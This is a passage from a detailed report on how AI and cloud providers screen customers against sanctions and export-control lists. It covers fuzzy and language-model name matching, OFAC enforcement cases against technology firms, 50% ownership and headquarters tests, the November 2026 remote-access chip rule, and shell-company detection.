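| Arabic-origin name in Turkish spelling | 69% | 74% |

The last row includes names such as Abd al-Rahman, which becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish. The screen missed nearly a third of these people, although none of them was trying to hide. Someone who did want to evade it could choose the least familiar legitimate spelling. The embeddings found 22 more of the 1,200 listed people but also flagged about 500 more eligible customers. Huyut generated the spellings by rule, and real customers' spellings will differ, so his percentages are only a rough guide. However, the screen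 handled foreign spellings much worse than typing errors, which suggests that a provider that tests its screen only with typos will greatly overestimate how well it works.

### Adding up the evidence from several fields

A name is rarely the only thing a provider knows about a customer. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a model for combining the evidence from several fields, and it is still the standard one. As Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* explains, it needs three kinds of number:

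- the prior probability that two records match before anyone compares them
- *m*, the probability that a field agrees if the two records belong to the same party
- *u*, the probability that it agrees if they belong to different parties.

Agreement on a field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the total weight, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the odds that the records match:

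odds of a match = prior odds × 2^(total weight).

Suppose a customer and a list entry share a surname, given name and birth year. The values of *m* and *u* here are invented but plausible.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Agreement adds | Disagreement adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | −4.3 bits |
| Given name | 0.90 | 0.005 | 7.5 bits | −3.3 bits |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 0.02 | 5.6 bits | −5.6 bits |

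The three agreements add up to about 19.7 bits, which multiplies the odds that the customer is the listed person by roughly 838,000. If the prior odds were one in a million, the odds are still only 0.84 to 1, a probability of about 45.6%. If the birth years differ, the total falls to about 8.5 bits and the probability to about 1 in 2,900.

More detail in a single field can be enough to decide whether two records refer to the same person. If birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years, two strangers would share a full date about once in 18,000 comparisons. Agreement on the full date would then add about 14 bits of evidence, compared with 5.6 for the year alone, and would raise the probability of a match above 99%. A provider that asks only for the year of birth, perhaps to protect privacy, loses most of this evidence.

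For a large provider, even a prior of one in a million is too high. In the earlier example, a million accounts include 100 restricted parties. If the provider screens them against a list of 10,000 people on which each of the 100 appears once, only 100 of the 10 billion possible pairs of customer and entry are true matches, so the prior is one in 100 million. A pair that agrees on both names and the birth year would then have a probability below 1% of being a true match. If it agrees on both names and the full date of birth, the probability would be about 75%.

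The values of *m* and *u* also vary from name to name. If 5% of a provider's customers share a surname, agreement on it adds 4.2 bits, not 6.6. The two Khalid Mehmoods in the earlier table show how misleading common names can be. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes them as two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons with the same name and country but different fathers and national ID numbers. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher scored the pair 0.98. Adding separate weights for surname and given name makes common names even more misleading, because the simple form of the model assumes that the fields are independent, but people from one region tend to share both kinds of name.

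The value of *m* is lower for names that people romanise in many ways. If a surname agrees in only 70% of true matches, a disagreement should subtract 1.7 bits rather than the 4.3 in the table. A provider that uses one set of weights for everybody will therefore miss more restricted parties with Arabic or Russian names than with English ones, and raise more false alarms about people with common names. Estimating the weights separately for each language would reduce both errors, but it requires enough confirmed matches in each language, which few AI companies are likely to have.

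The British government uses this model routinely. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how the ministry links records from prisons, probation and courts, treating two records as the same person when the probability of a match is above a set level. The ministry compares names, dates of birth and addresses. AI providers often have less information, and a company on the Entity List has no date of birth. For companies, a registration or tax number is the best substitute, because two different firms should almost never share one.

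### Language models as matchers

Language models can use knowledge that string comparison does not use, for example that "Int'l" means "International" or that two street numbers are on opposite sides of a road. Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board tested in September 2025 whether this improves sanctions screening.

The researchers took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, covering ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compared each with four strings: an identical one, an unrelated one, a variant that should match and a similar one that should not. They used GPT-4o to suggest the last two kinds in small batches, which they then reviewed. For instance, "Havin Bank Limited" should match "Havin Bank Ltd" but not "Haven Banking Co."

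A larger and a smaller model from each of four families scored every pair from 0 to 100.

| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout 17B |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | Mistral Small |
| Nova | Nova Pro | Nova Micro |

The competing methods were Levenshtein, Jaro-Winkler, token sort, token set and a "weighted ratio", which chooses between several fuzzy methods according to the lengths of the strings. Allen and Hatfield compared the results at thresholds between 80 and 95.

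On the raw text, the larger language models produced 91% fewer false positives than the average fuzzy method and found 40% more true matches. Much of the gain in true matches came from abbreviations, and it shrank to about 17% after the researchers normalised 17 common terms in names and 37 in addresses. The larger models produced 92% fewer false positives and found 11% more true matches than the best baseline, which was the weighted ratio on normalised text. The smaller models found as many extra true matches and reduced false positives by 80%. Changing the threshold made little difference to the language models' results, because most of their scores were close to 0 or 100.

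These are relative changes, and Allen and Hatfield show the absolute rates only in charts. No system can find more than all the true matches, so a gain of 11% means that the best fuzzy baseline missed at least about one in ten true matches. The false positive rate can't be worked out in a similar way. If the 92% reduction applied to the invented provider with a million accounts, its 9,999 false alarms would fall to about 800, but nearly nine in ten alerts would still be false.

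The test also favoured language models in some ways. It left out individuals' names, and all ten countries mainly use the Roman alphabet, although the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The definition of a false positive is debatable too. "Haven Banking Co." could be a careless spelling of "Havin Bank", and a strict compliance officer might want to see that alert. A model that rejects the match with high confidence produces fewer false positives on this test but might clear a restricted party in practice.

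Language models are slow, which limits where a provider can use them. The larger ones took about 180 seconds to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. At the larger models' rate, comparing a million customers with 10,000 list entries one pair at a time would take about 140 years. Allen and Hatfield therefore also tested a cascade, which accepts pairs with a weighted ratio above 98, rejects those below 45 and sends only the rest to a language model. It cut the larger models' average time to 99 seconds, or 49 with the fastest model, with virtually the same accuracy. They did not estimate the cost in dollars, or the working time that fewer false alerts would save. Half a second per candidate match is fast enough for a cloud provider opening an account, and the cost of reviewing false alerts probably matters more.

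Smith and colleagues provide absolute rates on harder and more varied data. They tested matchers on samples of record pairs drawn from 293 sources, using OpenSanctions analysts' earlier judgments of whether each pair referred to the same entity. The false match rates below are calculated from the shares of correct and incorrect answers that Smith and colleagues published.

| Matcher | True matches missed | Non-matches wrongly accepted |
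|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 0.6% | about 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.7% | about 13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | about 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3% | about 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | about 3% |

The 62% does not predict how many customers a provider would flag, because the non-matches had all survived candidate selection and so already looked alike. OpenSanctions also deliberately sets a low threshold, since analysts check the results. The miss rates probably understate how often screening would miss a restricted party, because over 40% of the true matches were secondary records, such as a politician's terms of office, which the database merges automatically once it has merged the people. The differences between models are still useful. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the fewest wrong matches but missed about nine times as many true ones as GPT-4o, so a provider that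 compared only false alarms would have chosen the worst of the tested models for catching restricted parties.

Language models are still weak at matching names written in foreign scripts. Smith and colleagues found that the models' errors were concentrated in transliteration and in small discrepancies, such as a date off by one. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by asking it in Marathi whether two names belonged to the same person. The model recognised 35.1% of true pairs when both names were in Latin letters, but 8.5% when both were in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi. It still rejected almost all the false pairs. Larger models may do better, but a provider should measure accuracy for each script its customers use.

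Huyut found a related problem with names in Latin letters. One model, gemma-4-31b, escalated only 7 eligible customers, while the rule based on birth dates escalated 298. But the model also cleared 17 of 1,097 listed people, mostly because it treated names with reordered words or typing errors as different names. An ordinary token-sort comparison would have matched the reordered names. Huyut suggests using a fixed rule to compare the dates and a language model to judge only the names, but he did not test that combination.

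Vendors report even better results, but they have products to sell. SymphonyAI advertises a trial in which its software removed 56% of false positives and kept every true match. Socure advertises a twentyfold reduction in false positives. Keeping every true match is weak evidence if a trial included only a few. If a trial included ten restricted parties, a product that misses 20% of such parties would still catch all ten about one time in nine.

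### How technology companies missed listed parties

OFAC's settlements with four technology companies show how screening fails in practice. In each case the company reported itself.

| Company | Period of apparent violations | Value of transactions | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal | 2009–2013 | $43,934 | $7,658,300 |
| Apple | 2015–2017 | $1,152,868 | $466,912 |
| Amazon | 2011–2018 | about $269,000 | $134,523 |
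| Microsoft | 2012–2019 | $12,105,190 | $2,980,266 |

Apple's failure to match SIS was the simplest error. The list entry included the company's name, address, and registration and tax numbers, so Apple could have compared several fields even if its name matching was poor. Apple made 47 payments for the blocked apps while SIS was on the list. According to OFAC, Apple later reconfigured its tool to handle variations in spelling and capitalization and each country's business suffixes, and began reviewing the tool's logic every year.

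Amazon's screening did not flag orders to "Yalta, Krimea", even though Yalta is a city in Crimea, which was under US sanctions. A list of cities and alternative spellings would have caught this. But OFAC (2020) also found several hundred instances in which Amazon failed to flag the correctly spelled names and addresses of listed people. Fuzzy matching would not have helped with those, because even an exact comparison should have found them. Either Amazon did not screen the relevant data or its system was not working as intended. A provider can easily check for such failures by regularly submitting test customers with names copied from the list.

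PayPal employees dismissed six alerts about a customer on a US restricted-party list before the company blocked his account, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 25, 2015* (2015). The US government listed Kursad Zafer Cire as a weapons proliferator in January 2009. PayPal's filter, which was not "working properly", missed him for about six months and then flagged his account five times between July and November. A different employee dismissed each alert without asking for more information. When the filter flagged him again in February 2013, an employee restricted the account and obtained a copy of his passport. His date and place of birth matched the list, but the employee dismissed that alert too, apparently having misunderstood what had caused it. PayPal blocked the account after a seventh alert in April 2013.

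Cire's 136 transactions totaled $7,092 but accounted for $17 million of the $17.02 million base penalty from which OFAC calculated the settlement. OFAC considered this part of the case egregious because PayPal had ignored repeated warnings. A provider that lowers its match threshold without hiring enough reviewers takes a similar risk, because each alert it carelessly dismisses becomes evidence that it had been warned.

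Microsoft had the widest range of failures. Many customers in Russia and China gave their details in their own scripts, but Microsoft did not screen for listed parties' Cyrillic or Chinese names. It also missed common variations of names. Its databases held names, addresses and tax numbers that together could have identified restricted parties, but its screening did not combine them. It was also slow to check existing customers when the list changed. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations, which benefited more than 100 sanctioned parties. Microsoft has since moved from screening individual transactions to screening its data continuously, and has assembled an investigative team fluent or proficient in 16 foreign languages.

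Better name matching could not have prevented all of these violations. Resellers did not always tell Microsoft who the final customer was. In one case, Microsoft's screening rejected a subsidiary of the sanctioned Russian company Stroygazmontazh, but some Microsoft Russia employees then placed the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym. Microsoft also failed to identify unlisted companies that were at least half owned by sanctioned parties.

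The names of such subsidiaries often don't show who owns them. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) tested how well software can find these links, using US federal contract records in which suppliers report their ultimate parents. One such link is between Blue Aerospace and its parent, Heico. In almost a quarter of the true pairs, the two names had no distinctive word in common, and none of the five matching methods tested recognised more than 4.7% of those pairs. Most were lost before any scoring, because seven ways of choosing candidates, including phonetic codes, addresses and embeddings, together proposed only 6.8% of them. Even a perfect matcher would have missed the other 93.2%. To find them, a provider needs records of who owns the company.

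## Tracing ownership when the rules differ on who counts

Once a provider has a customer's ownership records, it must decide whether the owners make the customer a restricted party. US sanctions, US export controls and developers' terms of service use different tests, so a customer can pass one and fail another. The results can conflict even when a customer discloses everything instead of hiding owners behind shell companies.

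### Five tests

The simplest test is whether the customer's own name is on a list. The Treasury's ownership test also covers companies that are not on any list. Under guidance that OFAC issued in August 2014, Americans may not deal with a company if parties whose property OFAC has blocked together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Americans would have been barred from dealing with SIS, the Slovenian developer that Apple missed, even if OFAC had listed only its majority owner.

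The Commerce Department traditionally treated a subsidiary of an Entity List company as a separate legal person. A listed parent was a warning sign that the exporter had to look into, but it did not create a licence requirement by itself. The department's Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the licence requirements to any foreign company in which parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or certain Treasury lists together own 50% or more. About six weeks later the department suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

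In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations whose ownership puts them under control from a region it does not serve, such as China, wherever they operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions, even if those companies are not on any government list.

Commerce also applies a headquarters test. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. This requirement stayed in force when Commerce stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule on AI chips in 2025. Some exporters thought it had lapsed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) corrected them.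 As Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* points out, an exporter therefore cannot clear a customer just because it is in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia. On 19 November 2026, Commerce extended the test to companies that rent the chips remotely.

| Test | What counts | Where the line is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | The customer's own name | On the list or not | In force |
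| Treasury's 50% rule | Shares held by parties that Treasury has blocked | 50% or more in total | In force |
| Commerce's Affiliates Rule | Shares held by parties on the Entity List and certain other lists | 50% or more in total | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Shares held by companies with headquarters in unsupported regions | More than 50%, or control through ownership | In force |
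| Commerce's headquarters test | Location of the customer's headquarters and its ultimate parent's | In Macau or an arms-embargoed country | In force; covers remote compute since 19 November 2026 |

Treasury's rule and the Affiliates Rule depend on the owners' identity, while the other two ownership tests depend on their location. For example, Treasury's rule does not affect a German company wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese appliance maker, but Anthropic may not serve that company, and a supplier needs a licence to send it advanced chips. If a blocked Colombian trafficker owns the German company instead, Treasury's rule applies and the two location tests do not. A provider that runs only one of these tests will clear customers it should have refused under another.

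Even the country lists differ. Under a US rule from January 2026, applicants for licences to export certain AI chips must list any remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, according to the Federal Register. Country Group D:5 is longer and includes Myanmar. A provider that copied the January list into its screening software would miss a Myanmar-owned tenant when applying the November rule.

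### Adding up indirect stakes

The 50% rules sound simple, but companies often own other companies, and the usual way of calculating an indirect stake gives the wrong answer.

Suppose Treasury has blocked two firms, L1 and L2. L1 owns 45% of a holding company, H, and L2 owns 10%. H owns 60% of the applicant, A. Nobody has listed H or A.

OFAC adds the blocked parties' stakes in H together, which gives 55%. That is above 50%, so OFAC treats H as blocked too. H's entire 60% stake in A then counts, so A is also blocked. An investor would instead multiply 55% by 60% and calculate the blocked parties' share of A as only 33%. A screener who used the investor's method would clear A by mistake.

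Now suppose L2 sells part of its stake in H and keeps 4%. The blocked firms then own 49% of H, so H is no longer blocked and none of its stake in A counts. A is clear, although the blocked firms' multiplied share of A has fallen only from 33% to 29.4%.

A program can apply the rule to a larger group of companies by working outwards from the listed parties:

1. Mark every blocked party.
2. Mark any company in which marked parties together own at least 50%.
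3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more companies.

This procedure also works when companies own shares in one another, which would send a simple search up the ownership chain round in circles.

Multiplying stakes can also cause false alarms. Suppose L1 owns 49% of a different holding company, which owns 60% of applicant B, and L1 owns another 30% of B directly. Multiplying gives L1 an indirect stake of 29.4%, for a total of 59.4%. But the holding company is not blocked, so only the direct 30% counts and B is clear.

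The two methods disagree most in long chains. If a blocked party owns exactly half of a company, which owns half of another, which owns half of a third, the third company is off limits even though the blocked party's share, multiplied down the chain, is 12.5%. But a company is not off limits if a blocked party directly owns 49% of it.

The result also depends on which stakes a provider adds together. If L1 is only on the Entity List and L2 is only on Treasury's, Treasury's rule counts only L2's 10% of H. Commerce's Affiliates Rule would add the two stakes if L2 is on one of the Treasury lists it covers. H and A would then need a licence under the Affiliates Rule but would not be affected by Treasury's.

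Anthropic's rule also counts indirect ownership, but its announcement did not explain how to calculate it, so two competent reviewers could reach different decisions about A from the same shareholder register. Suppose L1 and L2 are Chinese companies, H is headquartered in Singapore, and A is headquartered in Malaysia. Under OFAC's method, Chinese companies own more than half of H and therefore count as owning H's 60% of A, so Anthropic could not serve A. If Anthropic multiplied the stakes instead, A would be 33% Chinese-owned and would pass the 50% test.

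Ownership records often have gaps, but a provider doesn't always have to fill them. If blocked parties own 30% of a company and the provider cannot identify the holders of another 8%, the blocked share is at most 38% and the company is clear. If blocked parties own 45% and the same 8% is unidentified, their share could be as high as 53%, and the provider needs to find out more.

In this second situation, the Affiliates Rule requires an exporter that knows of a listed owner but can't establish the size of its stake to obtain a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* asks how Commerce would decide such an application if it couldn't work out the percentages either. It also asks how much checking Commerce expects when nothing suggests a problematic owner. The firm hoped that a small exporter could submit the results of a public internet search or hire a screening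 company. If Commerce lets the suspension expire without answering these questions, cautious exporters may refuse companies whose records are merely incomplete.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import advanced US chips could often rent them abroad. The Commerce Department said in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows this exemption by restricting the supply of the chips according to who will use them, though it does not declare cloud computing to be an export.

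A supplier of advanced chips, or of computers that contain them, needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies covered by the headquarters test. The requirement also applies to US-origin chips inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value. Commerce reviews applications case by case.

US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, which the government can infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A data centre that sees signs that a tenant's parent is Chinese, and avoids asking about it, might therefore have "knowledge". Treasury can impose civil penalties for sanctions violations without proving any knowledge, so an honest mistake about ownership is riskier under its rules.

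The rule's "robust due diligence" requirement is much broader than the licensing test. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it includes "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or D:5 countries. A data centre has to look for a Chinese investor with 5% of a Canadian start-up, even though the start-up's headquarters and ultimate parent may both be in Canada. Refusing every customer with such an investor would create false alarms that the rule does not require.

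#### How much compute counts

The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
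|---|---|---|
| The weakest chip that Commerce controls on TPP alone | 4,800 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| A chip at the limit in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | about 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

The figure of 4,800 comes from Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Commerce also controls some weaker chips that have high performance for their area. The limit of 21,000 comes from a rule in the Federal Register (2026). The Nvidia chip figures are calculated from the company's published speeds, excluding the higher speeds it advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

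A customer can do serious work below this threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has about the same processing speed as the H200. A tenant with 750 H200s could run that many chip-hours in a little over five months. As chips get faster, it will also take fewer of them to reach the threshold, unless Commerce raises the threshold.

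An operator cannot always avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites that each give a Chinese customer 300 H200s provide about 4.7 million TPP apiece. If the sites are linked, their total of about 14.2 million crosses the threshold.

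It is less clear how to count compute rented by several customers. The Bureau's explanation of the rule refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 500 H200s from one data centre. Each has about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold, but together they have about 79 million. A cautious operator would count the total. Morrison Foerster suggests that multi-site operators consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest, and that the industry comment on the threshold and how compute is added up.

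#### Existing customers and changes of use

The control also applies after a data centre has received its chips. If the data centre later starts providing significant compute to a company with a Chinese parent, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. A licence would presumably also be needed if a Chinese company bought an existing tenant. A provider therefore has to keep checking who owns its large customers.

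Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Applying by the deadline isn't enough, so an operator depends on how quickly Commerce processes its application. Public comments close on 19 January, leaving Commerce little time to clarify the rule before the deadline.

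Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt. Commerce says that they do not pose the same national security threat. A Chinese video company could therefore rent a large cluster to recommend clips, but its supplier would need a licence if the company trained a large language model on the same machines. Ownership records would be the same in both cases, so the data centre needs evidence of what the customer is running and needs to notice if that changes.

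The rule seems not to cover chips that stay inside the United States. Although it applies to data centres "wherever located", the licence requirement concerns exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that an American data centre buys and keeps in the United States involves none of these. A Chinese tenant renting from a data centre in Virginia would therefore probably be outside this rule, although sanctions and the provider's own terms could still apply.

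Under the same rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, according to The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026). A company with an American ultimate parent can also qualify. A supplier that wrongly accepts a customer's claim to be American could therefore send it chips without the required licence.

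### Where a company has its headquarters

With so much depending on the word "headquartered", one would expect a definition. The Bureau's guidance of May 2026 uses both "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company" without defining either. The summary at the start of the November rule does not explain how to locate a company's headquarters. (The guidance also lets "bona fide operators" of data centres continue using the chips they have, and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it doesn't define that term either.)

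Place of incorporation is the easiest thing to check, but it would be a poor definition because a provider that relied on it alone would clear many of China's largest technology companies. The parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which are not in Country Group D:5.

A registered business address is not much better, since a company can rent one. The most sensible evidence is probably where the senior managers work and make decisions. American courts use a similar test to decide which state a company belongs to in a lawsuit. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court defined a company's principal place of business as its "nerve center", where its officers direct and coordinate its activities, and added that this should not simply be an office where the company holds board meetings. Commerce does not have to follow that decision,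 but a provider that has recorded where the chief executive, finance director and most of the senior staff work can at least justify its answer.

"Ultimate parent" is ambiguous in the chain above. If a parent must own more than half of a company, the ultimate parent of A is H, because no single shareholder has a majority of H. H is in Singapore, so A passes. If the largest shareholder of H counts as its parent, the ultimate parent is L1, which is Chinese, and A fails. The 50% rules allow a provider to add the stakes of L1 and L2 together, but the term "ultimate parent" does not obviously allow this, since only one company can be at the top.

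### Hard cases

The table applies three of the tests to a customer in Singapore. R is an investor headquartered in China that Treasury has blocked.

| Situation | Treasury's 50% rule | Anthropic's ownership rule | Commerce's headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and an American firm each own exactly 50% | Off limits | Passes the 50% test, but R may have control | Depends on whether a half-owner is a parent |
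| R owns 30% and appoints most of the directors | Clear | R may have control | Depends on whether a parent needs a majority of the shares |
| R owns no shares but controls the firm by contract | Clear | Unclear, since the rule refers to ownership | Depends on whether a parent needs any shares |
| R has no role; the firm's Chinese founders own it and moved it from Beijing | Clear, unless the founders are blocked | Passes the 50% test | Depends on whether the headquarters really moved |

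Treasury's threshold is "50 percent or more" and Anthropic's is "more than 50%", so software that uses one threshold for both will get one of them wrong when a stake is exactly 50%. If R sold one share to its American partner, the joint venture would no longer be off limits under Treasury's rule, although R could probably still block any major decision.

The company whose directors R appoints is not automatically blocked, because OFAC does not treat control as enough without sufficient ownership. OFAC still advises caution, because it may list such a company later and because a blocked person must not take part in the transaction. An American provider could therefore serve the company but should not let one of R's blocked executives sign the contract.

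Many Chinese technology groups that sell shares abroad do so through an offshore company that has contracts with, but no shares in, the Chinese business that holds the operating licences. The contracts give the offshore company the business's profits and the power to make its decisions, an arrangement called a variable interest entity. A screener that looked only at shareholdings would conclude that the two companies were unrelated, but a provider can usually find the contracts in the group's public filings.

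Relocation is harder to judge. Manus, which makes an AI agent, was founded in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A company like this may have moved its managers and staff, or it may have rented an office and left everyone in Beijing. If it really has moved and has no Chinese parent, Commerce's headquarters test does not cover it, whatever its founders' nationality. Anthropic's 50% test counts ownership by companies in unsupported regions and does not mention individuals, so the founders' own shares would not count towards it.

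#### Universities and people with two affiliations

A university laboratory usually has no shareholders, so an ownership percentage can't decide its status. The provider first has to establish whether the laboratory is a separate legal entity. If a listed university's laboratory is just a department, an order from it is an order from the university. A company the university set up to sell the laboratory's work is a separate entity, and the 50% rules can apply to it. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, such a company does not need a licence merely because the university is on the Entity List. But if the company is in China, the headquarters test covers it anyway.

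Joint laboratories are harder to screen. Suppose a university in Singapore runs one with a listed Chinese university, and the Singapore side opens the account. The account holder is eligible, but some users may work for the Chinese university. The November rule covers compute provided "to or for" an entity, so the provider should find out who will use the cluster and whose research it will support. The agreement between the universities usually sets out who contributes staff and who owns the results, so it would be better evidence than the account name.

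The same question arises with individuals. An engineer may work for a Singapore start-up and hold a visiting post at a listed Chinese university. Ownership tests don't apply to individuals, and her visiting post doesn't make the start-up Chinese. The start-up is the customer when she uses its account for its products. But if she uses the account to train a model for the university, the university benefits, and the provider may be serving a restricted party.

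A provider cannot learn this from her CV. It could ask the start-up to confirm that staff use the account only for the start-up's work, and look more closely if her usage is large or the university appears in her project files. Refusing everyone with a Chinese affiliation would turn away many researchers whose work has nothing to do with a restricted party, though it would be easier to administer.

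### Ownership lines or control tests

Lawyers call rules with a fixed threshold, such as the 50% rules, bright-line rules. Their main advantage is that anyone with the same records should get the same answer. A provider can automate them and test the software, a customer can work out its own status before applying, and an auditor can show when a provider has made a mistake.

The disadvantage is that restricted parties also know where the line is. L2 needed to sell only 6% of H to make A eligible. The buyer could be a friendly investor, and the sale would not have to change who runs A. A would no longer be a restricted party under the rule, so clearing it would not count as a miss, even though the blocked firms might still get the compute.

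Treasury has sometimes required more than a smaller shareholding. In 2018 it sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and En+, an energy and metals group in which he owned about 70%. It lifted the sanctions on En+ in January 2019, after he had reduced his stake to just under 45% and accepted a 35% limit on his voting rights and a board with a majority of independent directors. Treasury evidently thought that he could have kept control with the 45% stake if it had not imposed the other conditions.

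Control tests try to deal with this. Britain uses one alongside an ownership threshold. Its sanctions cover a company if a listed person owns more than half of it, can appoint most of its board, or can reasonably be expected to be able to have its affairs run as they wish. This comes closer to the purpose of the restrictions, since what matters is who can direct the company's use of a product. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its ownership rule, arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate.

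It is hard to decide where control ends. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the English Court of Appeal considered whether Vladimir Putin controlled a Russian state-owned bank through his political office. It thought that he did, and acknowledged that on this reading he could arguably control every company in Russia. Its remarks were not binding, because it had already decided the case on other grounds. A few weeks later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, a High Court judge preferred a narrower reading that covers influence someone already has over a company, not influence he could acquire. If senior judges disagree this much, compliance officers with only a shareholder register and a few hours are unlikely to be consistent.

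Suppose restricted parties direct 15 of the invented provider's 300 customers, ten through majority stakes and five through board seats or contracts. An ownership threshold can catch only the ten. A control test might catch all 15, but reviewers would also have to judge eligible customers with large foreign minority investors or unusual contracts. If there are 50 of these and reviewers wrongly find control in 10% of them, the provider refuses five eligible companies to catch five more restricted ones. That may be worthwhile for access to a large training cluster, but it probably isn't for an ordinary chatbot subscription.

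Commerce's headquarters test doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is quick to apply to most companies, which have one obvious head office and one obvious parent. It requires judgement for joint ventures, relocated companies and groups with no majority owner, and the answer matters most for these customers. Commerce could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing definitions with a few worked examples, as OFAC has done for its 50% rule.

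Until then, providers could reasonably refuse customers automatically only when a clear ownership or headquarters test requires it, and treat signs of control as grounds for further questions. The Affiliates Rule similarly treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that the exporter has to investigate. Providers should also record the percentages they find and the date of the records, not just whether the customer passed. If Commerce lets the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expire on 10 January 2027, some customers will need a licence the next day even though their ownership hasn't changed, and a provider that recorded only "cleared" will have to ask all its customers about their ownership again.

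## Detecting shell companies and hidden end users

An ownership test gives the right answer only if the provider knows who owns the customer and who will use the service. A restricted party can hide its ownership behind a shell company, or hide its use by having a real business buy the compute and pass it on. In either case, every document the provider sees may be genuine.

### Why a new company passes a list check

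Restricted-party lists contain companies that a government has already noticed. A company registered last month will not be on any of them, so a name check correctly finds nothing, however good the matching software is. For example, the second company that SIS used for its apps did not exist until after the sanctions listing.

Shell companies cost little to set up and run. When the authorities identify one, its owner can quickly open another, often at the same address, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *The Ghost in the Shell* (2024). Many owners use a corporate service provider, which registers and administers companies for clients and often lets them use its address. The article cites a New York Times investigation that traced nearly $4 billion of restricted chips entering Russia since 2022 to more than 6,000 companies. Officials can't list companies as fast as new ones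 appear, because each listing requires evidence and the agreement of several departments.

The Commerce Department has tried listing addresses as well as names. It put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List in June 2024 and added some in Turkey that August. Anyone who supplies a company at one of these addresses faces restrictions, whatever the company is called.

Address matches can also cause many false alarms. In 2012 the New York Times counted at least 285,000 businesses, including Apple, whose legal address was 1209 North Orange Street in Wilmington, Delaware. Commerce presumably had evidence that the addresses it chose were unusually risky. A provider compiling its own list would lack such evidence. If a customer's only link to a restricted party is a large agent's address, the provider should compare their directors, phone numbers and owners before drawing a conclusion.

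### What company registers can show

A company register usually gives the date of incorporation, former names, directors and registered address. Many also give shareholders and accounts, and some record charges (a lender's rights over the company's assets). These legal facts don't show who tells the directors what to do, who a shareholder is holding the shares for, or who logs in to the servers.

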